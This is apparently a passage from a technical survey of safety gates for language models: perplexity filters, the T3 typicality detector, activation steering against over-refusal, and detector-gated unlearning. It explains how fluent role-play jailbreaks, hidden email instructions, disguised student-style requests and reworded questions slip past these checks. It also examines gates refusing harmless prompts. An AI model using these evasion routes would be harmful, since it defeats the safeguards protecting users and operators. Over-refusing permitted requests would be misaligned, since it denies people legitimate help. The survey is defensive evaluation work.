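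Some current software still includes perplexity filters. NVIDIA's *Jailbreak Protection*, a documentation page for its NeMo Guardrails library, describes one that uses a larger version of GPT-2 to score the beginning and end of prompts longer than 20 words. At the default threshold, it catches 49 of 50 GCG prompts and flags 0.04 per cent of harmless ones. The threshold is the second-lowest perplexity among those same 50 GCG prompts, so the first figure is not an independent test result. If the library can't reach the filter's server, it logs the failure and lets the prompt through.

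### Harmful requests in ordinary prose

Nobody needs to attack a perplexity filter to get a harmful request past it, because a clearly written one has ordinary perplexity.

Alon and Kamfonas found that the perplexities of 79 handwritten jailbreaks resembled those of regular text. They trained a classifier on perplexity and prompt length, and in the test set it caught 355 of 359 working GCG prompts but none of the 23 handwritten jailbreaks.

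In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) repeated the test with 100 jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, that rely on role-play, invented scenarios and similar framing. Their windowed filter flagged none of them at any of five thresholds. The paper reports this as zero detections in 3,000 records, but those records repeat the same 100 prompts across the five thresholds and six models. The model complied with the harmful request in 346 of the records.

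Results are similar for other kinds of attack. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested a perplexity filter at Google DeepMind on emails in which an attacker had hidden instructions for an AI assistant. The filter worked well when the instructions were unreadable strings but poorly when they were readable. Tehabsim and colleagues found that windowed perplexity caught an average of only 12 to 25 per cent of attacks across twelve families of jailbreak, depending on the model, with false positives capped at 5 per cent.

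### Harmless prompts with high perplexity

Perplexity filters refuse harmless prompts when the text is hard to predict. A model trained on little text in a language predicts the next word poorly in that language, and a typing error replaces a likely token with one or more unlikely ones. Code and mathematics contain names, numbers and symbols that the preceding text doesn't determine.

Alon and Kamfonas scored about 175,000 harmless prompts from seven collections. Some had perplexities ten times as high as those of the GCG prompts. The high scores came mostly from single words and short phrases, particularly those with non-English words, mathematical expressions, code, misspellings or unusual symbols. Short prompts get high scores because the model has to predict their first tokens with almost no context. One-word replies such as "yes" and "continue" had no defined perplexity.

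Adding prompt length to the classifier removed most of these errors, because GCG prompts are fairly long and most of the harmless prompts with extreme scores were short. The published results imply about one false alarm in roughly 26,000 harmless test prompts. However, these prompts came from the same collections as the classifier's training data. A long message in a language rare in GPT-2's training data would have high perplexity and be as long as an attack, so the classifier might well refuse it.

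NVIDIA warns that its filter will produce significantly more false positives on non-English text and code. Shi and colleagues expect the same for code, web addresses and mathematics, but neither source measures the increase. Jain and colleagues report an average refusal rate of 6 to 9 per cent for general instructions, but don't break it down by language or format.

*Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) offers some indirect evidence on how perplexity filters treat specialist language. It used Llama-2-7B to score passages from collections that question-answering systems search. Genuine passages had an average perplexity of 13.3 in HotpotQA, which covers general knowledge, and 20.1 in FiQA, which covers finance. The financial passages also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 13.9. These were documents rather than user prompts, but a single perplexity threshold would treat the two subjects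 differently.

### What windows gain and what they cost

As noted earlier, averaging can hide a short burst of nonsense in a long text. Suppose a prompt contains 480 ordinary tokens at 3 nats each and 20 random-looking tokens at 9 nats. The average is

$$\frac{480\times 3+20\times 9}{500}=3.24\ \text{nats}$$

so the 20 tokens raise the perplexity only from 20.1 to 25.5. That increase is well within the normal variation among the financial passages. A threshold low enough to catch this prompt would refuse a great deal of harmless text, and the dilution is worse for a gate that scores a whole conversation.

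A windowed filter avoids the dilution. Wherever the 20 tokens begin, at least one 10-token window lies entirely within them and has a perplexity of *e*<sup>9</sup>, or about 8,100.

The drawback is that average scores vary more across harmless windows than across harmless prompts. If the negative log-likelihood per token has a standard deviation of 3 nats and the tokens vary independently, the average over 500 tokens has a standard deviation of 0.13 nats, and the average over 10 tokens has one of 0.95. A surname, a web address and a serial number close together can push a window over the threshold even when the average for the whole prompt is far below it.

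The filter is also more likely to refuse a harmless prompt if the prompt is long, because it scores each prompt by its highest-perplexity window. A 500-token prompt has 50 windows of 10 tokens. If each harmless window had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding the threshold, the filter would refuse 4.9 per cent of harmless prompts of this length. To reduce that to 1 per cent, the developer would have to raise the threshold until only about one harmless window in 5,000 exceeded it.

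In Jain and colleagues' test, windowing raised the average false-positive rate by 2.6 percentage points, although it lowered the rate slightly on two of the five models. Shi and colleagues had better results on emails. Windows of 20 tokens gave the best trade-off, catching 81 per cent of the unreadable attacks with no false alarms on a set of harmless emails, and 90.5 per cent at a false-positive rate of 1 per cent. The best window length depends on the length of the attack string, which an operator doesn't know in advance.

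Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, point out that even a fluent attack string can cause a spike in windowed perplexity, but that an isolated spike does not prove an attack. They also note that technical documentation, multilingual text and specialist jargon can have high perplexity without being harmful. Their detector measures how uncertain the model is about each next token and keeps a running total of the excess over a normal level. After a single spike the total falls back to zero, so only a sustained rise triggers the alarm. This should prevent a false alarm from a stray serial number, but it is less clear that it would prevent one from a long block of code, where the uncertainty may also last.

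### How this differs from the image inversion

When a harmful request passes a perplexity filter, the cause is different from the one that made house numbers score above CIFAR-10 photographs. The image model was trained only on animals and vehicles, so house numbers were outside its training distribution. A general language model is trained on prose about almost everything, including poisons and fraud, so a well-written question on either subject is within its training distribution and the low perplexity is correct. The mistake is to treat fluency as evidence that a request is harmless.

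Averaging over tokens removes the advantage of short texts, but repetition can still lower perplexity even when the text is meaningless, as it did in one measured case. The GCG search begins with a row of 20 exclamation marks, and some of Alon and Kamfonas's prompts still ended in that row. All of these prompts had a perplexity below 18. They did not work as attacks, so accepting them did no harm.

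*Beyond Explicit Refusals* reports the clearest reversal. It compared genuine passages with ones that an attacker had planted for a question-answering system to retrieve. In the financial collection, the planted passages had an average perplexity of 11.4, against 20.1 for the genuine ones, and their perplexity varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.9. The AUROC was 0.197, so a random planted passage had higher perplexity than a random genuine one only about one time in five. In the other two collections the AUROC was 0.548 and 0.760, so flagging high perplexity worked at least slightly better than guessing. Rejecting low-perplexity passages instead would therefore help in the financial collection but hurt in the other two, and it would reject the most fluent genuine passages first.

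This has the same practical effect as the image inversion, but the experiment is different because the financial passages were not the scoring model's reference data. A model of general English may correctly assign a higher likelihood to bland financial prose than to technical prose. A closer counterpart would train a language model on one kind of text and show that it assigns a higher likelihood to another. Ren and colleagues' DNA experiment had roughly that design, and detection was weak but there was no inversion. The reversal has therefore been measured in language models, but these results do not establish that it has the same cause as in images.

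NVIDIA's library includes a second rule that flags prompts that are too predictable. It divides a prompt's length by its perplexity and flags high values, which come from long, fluent prompts. The median ratio was 47.32 for jailbreaks and 2.40 for other prompts. At the default threshold, the rule catches 31.19 per cent of jailbreaks and flags 7.44 per cent of other prompts, though some of those false alarms turned out to be mislabelled. Using both rules resembles the two-sided typicality test for images, except that the second rule also depends on length.

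### Comparing a fine-tuned model with its base

A likelihood ratio can remove some of the effect of how predictable a text is. For images and DNA, Ren and colleagues had to train a background model on corrupted data. With language models, a suitable second model often exists already, because developers usually make a specialised model by fine-tuning a general one, that is, by training it further on a narrower set of texts. Zhang (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, scores a text by

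$$\mathrm{LLR}(x)=\log p_{\text{ft}}(x)-\log p_{\text{base}}(x)$$

where *p*<sub>ft</sub> is the fine-tuned model and *p*<sub>base</sub> the original. A high value means that fine-tuning made the text more likely, so the detector treats it as familiar. The base model has learned from so much text that it can stand in for the foreign inputs.

Applying the entropy decomposition from the section on images to both models gives the average score for texts from any source *q*:

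$$\mathbb{E}_{q}[\mathrm{LLR}(x)]=D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{base}})-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(q\,\Vert\,p_{\text{ft}})$$

The entropy of the source cancels. What remains is whether the texts fit the fine-tuned model better than the base model.

If a bank fine-tunes an assistant on customers' questions, a clearly typed question might have a loss of 3.0 nats per token under the base model and 2.2 under the fine-tuned one, while a badly typed question might have losses of 4.5 and 3.8. The base model's perplexities are about 20 and 90, so a perplexity filter would treat the two questions very differently. The log-likelihood ratios between the two models are 0.8 and 0.7 nats per token, so both questions look familiar by that measure. A fluent question about football with a loss of 3.0 nats per token under both models has a log-likelihood ratio of zero and looks unfamiliar.

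Zhang reports that the ratio worked on near and far out-of-distribution text, on spam, and on questions outside a specialised question-answering system's field. Spam is the closest of these to a safety problem. A bank could use the ratio to keep its assistant on topic, but a fluent question about how to defraud the bank's customers might resemble the fine-tuning data more than the football question does. A general assistant has no narrow topic to enforce, because its users may ask about anything.

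The ratio may also be worse than perplexity at finding the strings developers built these filters to catch. If a random-looking token has a loss of 9 nats under both models, its ratio is zero. Adding twenty such tokens to 480 with a ratio of 0.8 lowers the average to 0.77, a change of 0.03 nats, compared with 0.24 for the plain average in the earlier example. Unless harmless prompts have very similar ratios, an operator would still need a windowed score to catch these strings.

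## Trust the Typical, a refusal gate trained only on safe text

Perplexity depends on wording, so a filter based on it lets through harmful requests written in ordinary prose. *Trust the Typical*, by Ganguly and colleagues, presents T3, which instead compares embeddings, which should reflect what a prompt is about. T3 learns only from safe prompts and flags new ones that don't fit their usual pattern. It adapts an image detector that Ganguly, Morningstar and colleagues introduced in *Forte* (2024).

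### From a prompt to a score

T3 passes each prompt through three text encoders (Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B, BGE-M3 and E5-Large-v2) and scales each embedding to length 1. It then computes four features for each encoder.

Around every reference prompt, T3 draws a ball just large enough to reach that prompt's *k*-th nearest neighbour among the reference prompts. It also draws a ball around the new prompt, which reaches the *k*-th nearest of the other new prompts in the same batch. Two counts follow. The first, *a*, is the number of reference balls that contain the new prompt, and the second, *b*, is the number of reference prompts inside the new prompt's ball. With *m* reference prompts, the features are

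$$\text{precision}=\mathbb{1}[a>0],\quad \text{density}=\frac{a}{km},\quad \text{recall}=\frac{b}{m},\quad \text{coverage}=\mathbb{1}[b>0]$$

where 𝟙 equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This recall feature is unrelated to the share of harmful prompts that a gate catches.

Suppose the embeddings lie on a line, *k* is 1, and the reference prompts are at 0, 1 and 3. Their balls have radii of 1, 1 and 2. A new prompt at 1.5 falls inside the balls around 1 and 3, so its precision is 1 and its density is 2/3. If the nearest other new prompt is at 2.5, the ball around 1.5 has a radius of 1 and contains one reference prompt, so recall is 1/3 and coverage is 1. If the nearest other new prompt is at 1.6 instead, the ball contains no reference prompts, so recall and coverage are both 0 even though the prompt at 1.5 hasn't changed.

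To learn which values are typical, T3 splits the safe prompts into two halves and treats one half as new. Each prompt in that half gets 12 numbers, four per encoder. T3 then fits either a Gaussian mixture, which combines several normal distributions into one density, or a one-class support vector machine (OCSVM), which draws a boundary around most of the examples. The score measures how atypical a new prompt's 12 numbers are, and the gate flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold. A prompt with unusually many close neighbours can therefore look atypical too, much as the typicality test for images flags likelihoods that are too high.

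The system needs little training data and adds little to running time. With only 1,000 safe examples, it reached an AUROC of about 0.90. Checking a small language model's output every 20 tokens increased running time by 1.5 to 6 per cent.

### What the published error rates measure

Ganguly and colleagues report that T3 with the OCSVM, at 95 per cent recall, flags 2.0 per cent of safe prompts in the test on OffensEval, a collection of offensive tweets. In the test on HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, they report that it flags 58.5 per cent of safe prompts, or 67 per cent with the mixture.

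The published error rates fit the image convention better, in which they are the share of harmful prompts that get through when the gate accepts 95 per cent of safe ones. One test used 46 harmful prompts and 250 safe ones, and its error rate of 4.35 per cent matches 2 out of 46 but no whole number out of 250. Every HarmBench rate in the tables is a multiple of 0.5 per cent, which fits a count out of 200 better than a count out of the 15,000 prompts in the safe test set.

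A third test used 1,500 safe and 600 toxic prompts, and several poor detectors had an F1 score of 0.8333. F1 combines the share of positive labels that are correct with the share of actual positives found. A detector that labels every prompt positive would also get 0.8333 if the safe prompts are the positives, but 0.444 if the toxic ones are.

The shares of missed prompts in the table below are based on this reading, and therefore on an assumed false-positive rate of 5 per cent. The last three columns give the AUROCs of simpler scores, which the researchers computed from text embeddings without T3's features.

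| Harmful prompts | T3 mixture, AUROC | T3 OCSVM, AUROC | Missed, mixture | Missed, OCSVM | Energy | Nearest neighbours | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OffensEval | 0.989 | 0.994 | 2.5% | 2.0% | 0.577 | 0.803 | 0.726 |
| Davidson (hateful and offensive tweets) | 0.987 | 0.991 | 3.7% | 3.5% | 0.508 | 0.772 | 0.629 |
| AdvBench | 0.968 | 0.958 | 15.8% | 17.3% | 0.549 | 0.425 | 0.272 |
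| JailbreakBench | 0.759 | 0.862 | 53.6% | 45.4% | 0.478 | 0.672 | 0.536 |
| HarmBench | 0.758 | 0.810 | 67.0% | 58.5% | 0.581 | 0.560 | 0.415 |
| MaliciousInstruct | 0.828 | 0.759 | 59.0% | 68.0% | 0.531 | 0.379 | 0.224 |
| BeaverTails | 0.728 | 0.608 | 78.5% | 87.6% | 0.517 | 0.221 | 0.252 |
| XSTest | 0.679 | 0.580 | 81.4% | 87.6% | 0.458 | 0.450 | 0.229 |

T3 does very well on tweets but poorly on most collections of harmful requests, the main thing a refusal gate has to stop. On XSTest, the OCSVM version misses 87.6 per cent of the prompts, while a gate that flagged 5 per cent of all prompts at random would miss 95 per cent.

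The paper also overstates T3's lead on tweets. It compares T3 with "the best baseline", giving that baseline's error rates as 75.2 per cent on OffensEval and 61.7 per cent on Davidson. Those rates belong to DuoGuard, a classifier trained to recognise harmful text. In the same table, Perspective API, a commercial toxicity classifier, has lower rates of 51.7 and 10.7 per cent. Perspective API also does slightly better than T3 on CivilComments, a set of toxic online comments.

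T3's results also depend heavily on the encoder. With a larger encoder of 4 or 8 billion parameters, T3 missed between 28 and 41 per cent of OffensEval, up from 2 to 2.5 per cent. T3's conference poster nevertheless calls the design "future-proof" because developers can swap in better embedding models.

### Harmful prompts that look more familiar than safe ones

The inversion seen in image models also appears in the Mahalanobis results. On AdvBench, the detector rated a random harmful request as more familiar than a random safe prompt almost three-quarters of the time. At the threshold that accepts 95 per cent of safe prompts, it accepted 99.8 per cent of harmful ones.

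A Gaussian mixture fitted directly to the embeddings had almost the same AUROC on AdvBench, 0.274. This adds little independent confirmation, because the mixture's eight components share one covariance matrix, so it works much like a Mahalanobis distance to several centres. The two methods' AUROCs differ by less than 0.003 on each of the six request collections in the table.

One likely cause is that AdvBench consists of short, plain instructions. The reference data contain many harmless instructions like these, along with longer and odder texts, so AdvBench may lie near the middle of the reference set, as images of house numbers did for a model trained on CIFAR-10. Ganguly and colleagues did not test this explanation. It can't be complete, because the nearest-neighbour score does not measure distance from a centre, yet it was also reversed. It was less reversed than Mahalanobis distance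 on AdvBench but slightly more reversed on BeaverTails.

Separating one pair of datasets well is weak evidence that a detector will separate another. In the paper's introductory example, Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe prompts from 2,000 toxic texts with an AUROC of 0.944. Those safe prompts all came from Alpaca, a dataset of instructions, whereas the main tests used a mixture of sources.

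The energy score stayed close to chance on all twelve collections in the appendix, with AUROCs from 0.458 to 0.590. Text encoders have no logits, so an energy score needs an added classifier. When Ganguly and colleagues adapted image methods to text, they trained a classifier to separate safe texts from synthetic background data. If the energy score used the same classifier, its poor results may reflect what that classifier learned, and they are weak evidence of how well the energy of a language model's own logits would perform.

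### Help from the rest of the batch

T3 reached an AUROC above 0.95 on AdvBench using the same kind of embeddings on which Mahalanobis distance gave misleading results. Some of that improvement may come from the other prompts in the test batch.

Two of the four features, recall and coverage, depend on the ball around the new prompt, which extends to its *k*-th nearest neighbor among the other new prompts in the batch. If all of those other prompts come from the same source as the reference data, a reference prompt is as likely to be close to the new prompt as another batch prompt is, whether or not the new prompt is harmful. The number of reference prompts inside the ball then has the same distribution for any new prompt, so recall and coverage contain no information about one harmful prompt among ordinary ones. They help when many similar harmful prompts arrive together, as happens when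 researchers score a whole benchmark.

In the paper's ablation on four test sets, T3 missed 0.1 to 1.6 per cent of harmful prompts with all four features, and 20.8 to 34.9 per cent with only precision and density. If a deployed gate follows the published definitions, the second range is the better estimate of how often it would miss a lone attacker's prompts. Batching may particularly help T3 on AdvBench, where many requests are near-duplicates. Mixing each AdvBench prompt into a batch of ordinary prompts would test this.

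The detector's scores also depend on batch size. Ganguly and colleagues prove that for safe prompts the recall feature averages *k*/*n*, where *n* is the number of new prompts in the batch. With *k* = 5 and 20,000 reference prompts, a ball contains on average 10 reference prompts when the batch has 10,000 new prompts, but 3,125 when it has 32. A model fitted to batches of 10,000 would therefore classify every prompt in a batch of 32 as atypical. The experiment on a running language model used batches of 32, but it measured only speed.

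The paper's theory also concerns whole collections. For large samples, it shows that average coverage approaches

$$1-\mathbb{E}\big[e^{-\lambda k\, r(y)}\big]$$

where *λ* is the ratio of reference prompts to new ones and *r*(*y*) is the density of safe prompts at *y* divided by that of the new prompts. Average coverage is highest when the two distributions match. The result holds for any mismatch, so a large batch of harmless gardening questions would lower coverage just as a batch of harmful requests would.

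### Whether T3 detects harm or a different source

In most of the tests, the harmful prompts came from the named benchmark and the safe ones from the general collections that supplied the reference data, so the two groups differ in more than harmfulness. For example, OffensEval consists of tweets, while the safe prompts are mostly instructions and questions for an assistant. A detector could get an AUROC near 1 on it by recognising tweets, without detecting offensiveness.

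The results fit this explanation. T3 does best on texts that don't look like requests to an assistant, and worst on several collections of short English requests. A fair test would score harmless and harmful texts from the same source. OffensEval contains inoffensive tweets, and XSTest contains harmless questions that share words with its harmful ones, but Trust the Typical used neither of these harmless sets as the safe group.

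WildGuardMix contains both harmful and harmless prompts, labelled for harm. Ganguly and colleagues counted its prompts as harmful if they were labelled either harmful or adversarial, so a harmless prompt in the style of a jailbreak counted as a correct detection when T3 flagged it. The safe group again came from the general collections. On the human-labelled part of WildGuardMix, T3 had AUROCs of 0.862 and 0.888 and missed more than a third of the prompts counted as harmful.

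The over-refusal test on OR-Bench is better designed because its safe and toxic prompts come from the same collection. With the mixture, T3 reached an AUROC of 0.911 and missed 22.2 per cent of the toxic prompts. With the OCSVM, it reached 0.934 and missed 25.2 per cent. Llama Guard, a classifier trained on harmful examples, missed 14.8 per cent. T3's features can therefore separate harmful requests from borderline harmless ones to a useful degree when the reference data resemble the traffic.

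For this test, though, the researchers refitted T3 on 3,500 harmless prompts from OR-Bench itself. They did not report how often users of the general version would have such prompts refused. If the error rates are misses, the threshold also fixed over-refusal at 5 per cent in advance, so the results can't support the paper's claim of a 75 per cent reduction.

### Languages and specialised subjects

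Ganguly and colleagues say that T3, trained on English alone, detects harm consistently in more than 14 languages. They scored up to 800 harmful prompts per language from each of two collections, RTP-LX and XSafety. With the OCSVM, the AUROC was between 0.977 and 0.982 in all 14 RTP-LX languages.

Trust the Typical reports no results for harmless prompts in each language. If the safe group was in English, a detector that flagged every non-English prompt would look excellent in 13 of the 14 languages. T3's AUROC on English was 0.980, so a high score doesn't require a change of language, but the harmful English prompts also came from a different source than the safe ones. T3 could produce such stable results if it detected harm in every language, or if it recognized text from RTP-LX.

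The safe prompts came from OpenAssistant, which contains conversations in many languages, so the test may have included harmless non-English prompts unless the researchers filtered them out. A combined score doesn't show how T3 classified those prompts. If the reference data also included non-English prompts, that would weaken the claim about English-only training. Until someone measures false alarms in each language, the evidence doesn't support using one threshold for all languages. The false alarms on Swahili in the benchmark by Feng and colleagues show that the problem arises in practice.

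The claims about specialised subjects have the same weakness. T3 had an AUROC above 0.995 on harmful requests about code and above 0.996 on those about human resources, but the paper gives no separate false-alarm rates for harmless requests in those fields. Such scores can respond strongly to subject. In one of the paper's examples, the reference data consisted of mathematics problems, and nearly all the methods separated them almost perfectly from texts on philosophy, literature and cooking. This sensitivity is useful for an assistant that should discuss only mathematics, but on a general assistant it could lead the gate to refuse a harmless question on a subject missing from the reference data.

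### When safe and harmful texts are almost the same

The clearest near-distribution failure came on Anthropic's hh-rlhf dataset, which pairs two responses to the same conversation, one chosen by annotators and one rejected. Ganguly and colleagues treated the chosen responses as safe and the rejected ones as harmful. Every method they tried, including T3 and the trained safety classifiers, had an AUROC of about 0.5.

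They blame the data. The chosen responses include plenty of toxic material, such as lists of profanities, so the detector learns that such text is typical. The two responses in a pair may also differ by a single word, and the cosine similarity of their embeddings was above 0.95. For embeddings of length 1, that means a distance below

$$\sqrt{2(1-0.95)}\approx 0.32$$

If the reference balls around the two responses have a radius of, say, 0.6, most balls that contain one response will also contain the other, and T3's features for the two will barely differ.

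A developer could address contamination by removing profanities from the reference data, but that would not separate two texts with nearly identical embeddings. The paper's appendix also lists hh-rlhf as one of four equal sources of the 40,000 safe prompts, although the main text names only the other three and says that the reference data contain no toxic examples. If the appendix is right, T3 got its strong results on tweets with some hh-rlhf data in its reference set, so contamination alone would be a poor explanation for the failure.

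The labels may also partly explain the failure. Annotators sometimes rejected a response because it was less helpful, which a safety detector shouldn't be expected to detect. The test shows that T3 can't detect a small difference in wording, but it doesn't measure how often such differences separate safe from harmful requests in practice.

As a counterexample, "Trust the Typical" reports a test on HILL, a jailbreak method that rewrites harmful demands as a student's questions, for instance by opening with "I am studying chemistry". T3 was fitted to 1,250 harmless prompts from Dolly, a collection of instructions, and distinguished 250 others from 46 HILL prompts with an AUROC of 0.98. The paper concludes that T3 works even against attacks designed to resemble safe questions, provided that developers choose the reference data carefully.

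The test had no control set of harmless questions in the same style. HILL prompts follow a recognisable pattern, so T3 may have detected the pattern rather than the harm, and it might also flag a real chemistry student's questions. T3 caught nearly all the disguised requests here but missed more than half of the plainer ones in HarmBench, which would be odd if it were detecting harm, though the narrower reference data could account for some of the difference. The sample is also small. With 2 misses in 46, the true miss rate could be as high as about 15 per cent.

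*Trust the Typical* suggests using T3 as a quick first check and sending borderline cases to a system that can reason about intent. In *PROOD*, Tint argues that detectors struggle with prompts that look harmless or depend on context because they judge each prompt in isolation, and proposes scoring the prompt and response together. This could help when an innocent-looking question produces a dangerous answer, but the gate would have to wait for at least part of that answer.

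### Energy Landscape Steering

*Mitigating Over-Refusal in Aligned Large Language Models via Inference-Time Activation Energy* (Jiang, Ou and colleagues, 2026) uses the word "energy" for something different. It introduces Energy Landscape Steering (ELS), which has no threshold and blocks nothing. ELS changes a model's internal activations while the model writes, to get it to answer harmless requests that it would otherwise refuse.

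An earlier version of the work, *Energy-Driven Steering* (2025), describes the training. The researchers gave a language model 1,000 harmless and 1,000 harmful medical prompts and recorded its activations. They labelled an activation good if the model had answered a harmless prompt or refused a harmful one, and bad if it had done the opposite. A small network for each layer then learned an energy *E*(*h*) for activations *h* by minimising

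$$L=-\log\frac{e^{-E(h^{+})/\tau}}{e^{-E(h^{+})/\tau}+\sum_{i=1}^{N}e^{-E(h_i^{-})/\tau}}$$

where *h*⁺ is a good activation, the *h*ᵢ⁻ are bad ones and *τ* is a temperature. The loss falls when the good activation has lower energy than the bad ones. During use, ELS moves each activation a little way downhill, from *h* to *h* − *η*∇*E*(*h*), where *η* sets the size of the step.

This raised Llama-3.1-8B's answer rate on difficult but harmless OR-Bench prompts from 57.3 to 82.6 per cent. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 10.0 per cent on JailbreakBench and fell from 10.7 to 9.4 per cent on a second test. AdaSteer, an existing steering method, reached 81.1 per cent on the harmless prompts but raised compliance on the two harmful-request tests to 13.0 and 13.5 per cent. Jiang and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot", so an evasive answer without one would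 count as compliance.

The labels make ELS a classifier, and the earlier version says that the loss is "effectively creating a classifier". If good activations have density *p*<sub>good</sub> and bad ones *p*<sub>bad</sub>, a flexible enough network minimises the loss with

$$E^{*}(h)=-\tau\log\frac{p_{\text{good}}(h)}{p_{\text{bad}}(h)}+c$$

where *c* is a constant. As with the two-margin loss for image classifiers, only the ratio matters. With the temperature of 0.1 that the researchers used, an activation ten times as common among the good examples as among the bad ones has an energy 0.23 below *c*. That is true whether the activation is ordinary or a million times rarer in both groups.

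A familiarity score should treat those two cases differently. As an out-of-distribution detector, the ELS energy would flag false refusals even though they are well represented in its training data. It could also pass an activation unlike anything in either group, because the loss doesn't determine the energy for such activations.

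## Unlearning gated by a detector: O3 and EUA

Unlearning aims to remove knowledge from a model, which neither T3 nor ELS does. The most direct way is to train the model against the forget set. Gradient ascent, for example, reverses ordinary training to make each answer in the forget set less likely. But this training can also damage the rest of the model's knowledge, which is stored in the same weights.

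Researchers often measure the damage with TOFU, a benchmark of 4,000 questions and answers about 200 fictional authors, 20 for each author. They fine-tune a model on all 4,000 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 per cent). The questions about the other authors are the retained data. Two more sets of questions, about real authors and world facts, show whether the model has lost other knowledge.

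Gao and colleagues gave a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model three TOFU deletion requests in a row. By the second request, gradient ascent had lowered the model's accuracy to zero, from 89.0 per cent on real authors and 86.3 per cent on world facts. Methods that also train on retained data do less harm, but a developer may no longer have that data or the right to use it. On a set of science questions, all such methods in the study did much worse when they had only 5 per cent of the retained data, about 250 examples.

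With a gate, the original model can keep answering ordinary requests. *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection* compares its gated system, GUARD-IT, with applying one fixed change to the model's activations for every request. The fixed change reduced a billion-parameter model's score on retained and general knowledge to zero. With the gate, the score stayed within 0.01 of the original model's score.

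### How O3 decides

O3 freezes the original model and trains an adapter beside it. If a layer has weights *W* and input *h*, its output becomes

$$h'=Wh+w(x)\,ABh$$

where *A* and *B* are the adapter's two small matrices and *w*(*x*) is the loading strength for question *x*. The adapter has about 20 million trainable parameters, compared with 6.8 billion in the model. One adapter serves all deletion requests, and a penalty in its training keeps the directions it uses for a new request at right angles to those it used for the previous one.

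The detector is a separate, much smaller text encoder, RoBERTa-large, which O3 trains on 80 per cent of the forget set and no other data. One part of its loss is

$$L_{\text{CEL}}=-\sum_{i,l,j}\Delta_{ilj}\log\Delta_{ilj},\qquad \Delta_{ilj}=\frac{e^{f_l(x_i^*)\cdot g_l(x_j)}}{\sum_k e^{f_l(x_i^*)\cdot g_l(x_k)}}$$

Here *x*<sub>i</sub>\* is question *i* with 15 per cent of its tokens masked, *f<sub>l</sub>* gives the encoder's average features at layer *l*, and *g<sub>l</sub>* gives the same features from a slowly updated copy of the encoder. The second part of the loss is the usual loss for predicting the masked tokens.

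The first part is an entropy, so it is lowest when each masked question resembles exactly one question in the batch. As written, it doesn't require that question to be the masked question's original. In a batch of two, Δ values of 0.9 for the original and 0.1 for the other question give an entropy of 0.33, and swapping the two values gives the same result. Training probably still matches each masked question to its original, because the encoder and its copy start out identical.

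At each layer, the detector then computes

$$s_l(x)=D_l^2(x)-1000\,\max_i\cos\big(f_l(x),f_l(x_i)\big)$$

The first term is the squared Mahalanobis distance from the new question to the forget set, and the second lowers the score when the new question is close to any single question in the set. If the highest cosine similarity falls from 0.99 to 0.95, the score rises by 40. Each question's scores form a vector with one entry per layer. O3 uses a one-class support vector machine to fit a sphere around the forget set's score vectors, then measures the new question's distance *d* from the sphere's surface.

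To turn this distance into a loading strength, O3 compares it with the distances of the forget set, whose fitted cumulative distribution is *P* and whose median is *d*<sub>0</sub>:

$$w(x)=\sigma\big(10\,[\,1-|P(d)-P(2d_0-d)|\,]\big)$$

where *σ* is the sigmoid function. A question at the median gets a strength of almost exactly 1. The strength falls on both sides of the median, so a question that fits the forget set unusually well also counts as less typical, as in the typicality test for images.

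As printed, the formula would load the adapter at half strength even for a completely unrelated question, because far from the median the bracket is 0 and the sigmoid of 0 is 0.5. Gao and colleagues, however, describe a range from 0 to 1 and suggest detaching the adapter when the strength is low. Accuracy on world facts barely changed in their tests, so their code probably differs from the printed formula.

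### Results on TOFU, and a variant of O3

After the third TOFU request, O3 correctly answered 15.5 per cent of the forget-set questions used in training, down from 85.3 per cent, and 19.7 per cent of those held out from training, down from 90.0 per cent. Accuracy fell only from 85.8 to 84.9 per cent on retained authors, and by 0.2 points each on real authors and world facts. An answer counted as correct if its embedding was closer to the true answer than to any of several false ones, so even "I don't know" could count as correct by chance.

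The detector was less accurate on questions that resembled the forget set. For the second request, its AUROC was 0.991 against world facts, 0.950 against real authors and 0.925 against the other fictional authors. If the scores of both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, a gate with an AUROC of 0.925 and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent would catch only about 65 per cent of forget-set questions.

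O3 trains a separate detector for each unlearning request and uses the highest of the resulting strengths, so false alarms could add up. If ten detectors each wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless questions, independently of one another, together they would flag 9.6 per cent. In a test with five successive requests, however, accuracy on retained authors fell only from 85.7 to 85.2 per cent.

Zhang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation Control Unlearning*, keep O3's detector, with an extra term in its loss, and change the adapter. Their update multiplies the original weights:

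$$W_x=(I+\beta BA)\,W$$

A penalty pushes *BA* towards a skew-symmetric matrix, one whose transpose is its negative. If *BA* is also small, *I* + *BA* is close to a rotation, and its angle grows in proportion to *β*. In two dimensions, a matrix with 0.1 and −0.1 off the diagonal turns a vector by about 0.1 radians, and *β* = 0.5 halves that angle. The angle is meant to let developers control the amount of forgetting.

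The system still needs thresholds to turn the detector's score into *β*, and Zhang and colleagues set them by hand. The adapter switches on at a score of 0.2 on TOFU and 10<sup>−80</sup> on the science questions. A developer could hardly guess the right threshold for a new forget set. *β* also jumps abruptly from 0 to 0.35 at the threshold.

The EUA paper reports that, after the first, second and third TOFU unlearning requests, the model using EUA still answered 9.4, 12.5 and 20.6 per cent of forget-set questions correctly, compared with 15.6, 33.1 and 30.9 per cent for O3. But the O3 paper reports 12.5, 15.8 and 15.5 per cent for O3. By those figures, O3 forgot more than EUA after the third request.

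### When a forgotten question looks unfamiliar

O3's gate responds to familiar questions, so someone can get the deleted material by asking for it in a way the detector doesn't recognise.

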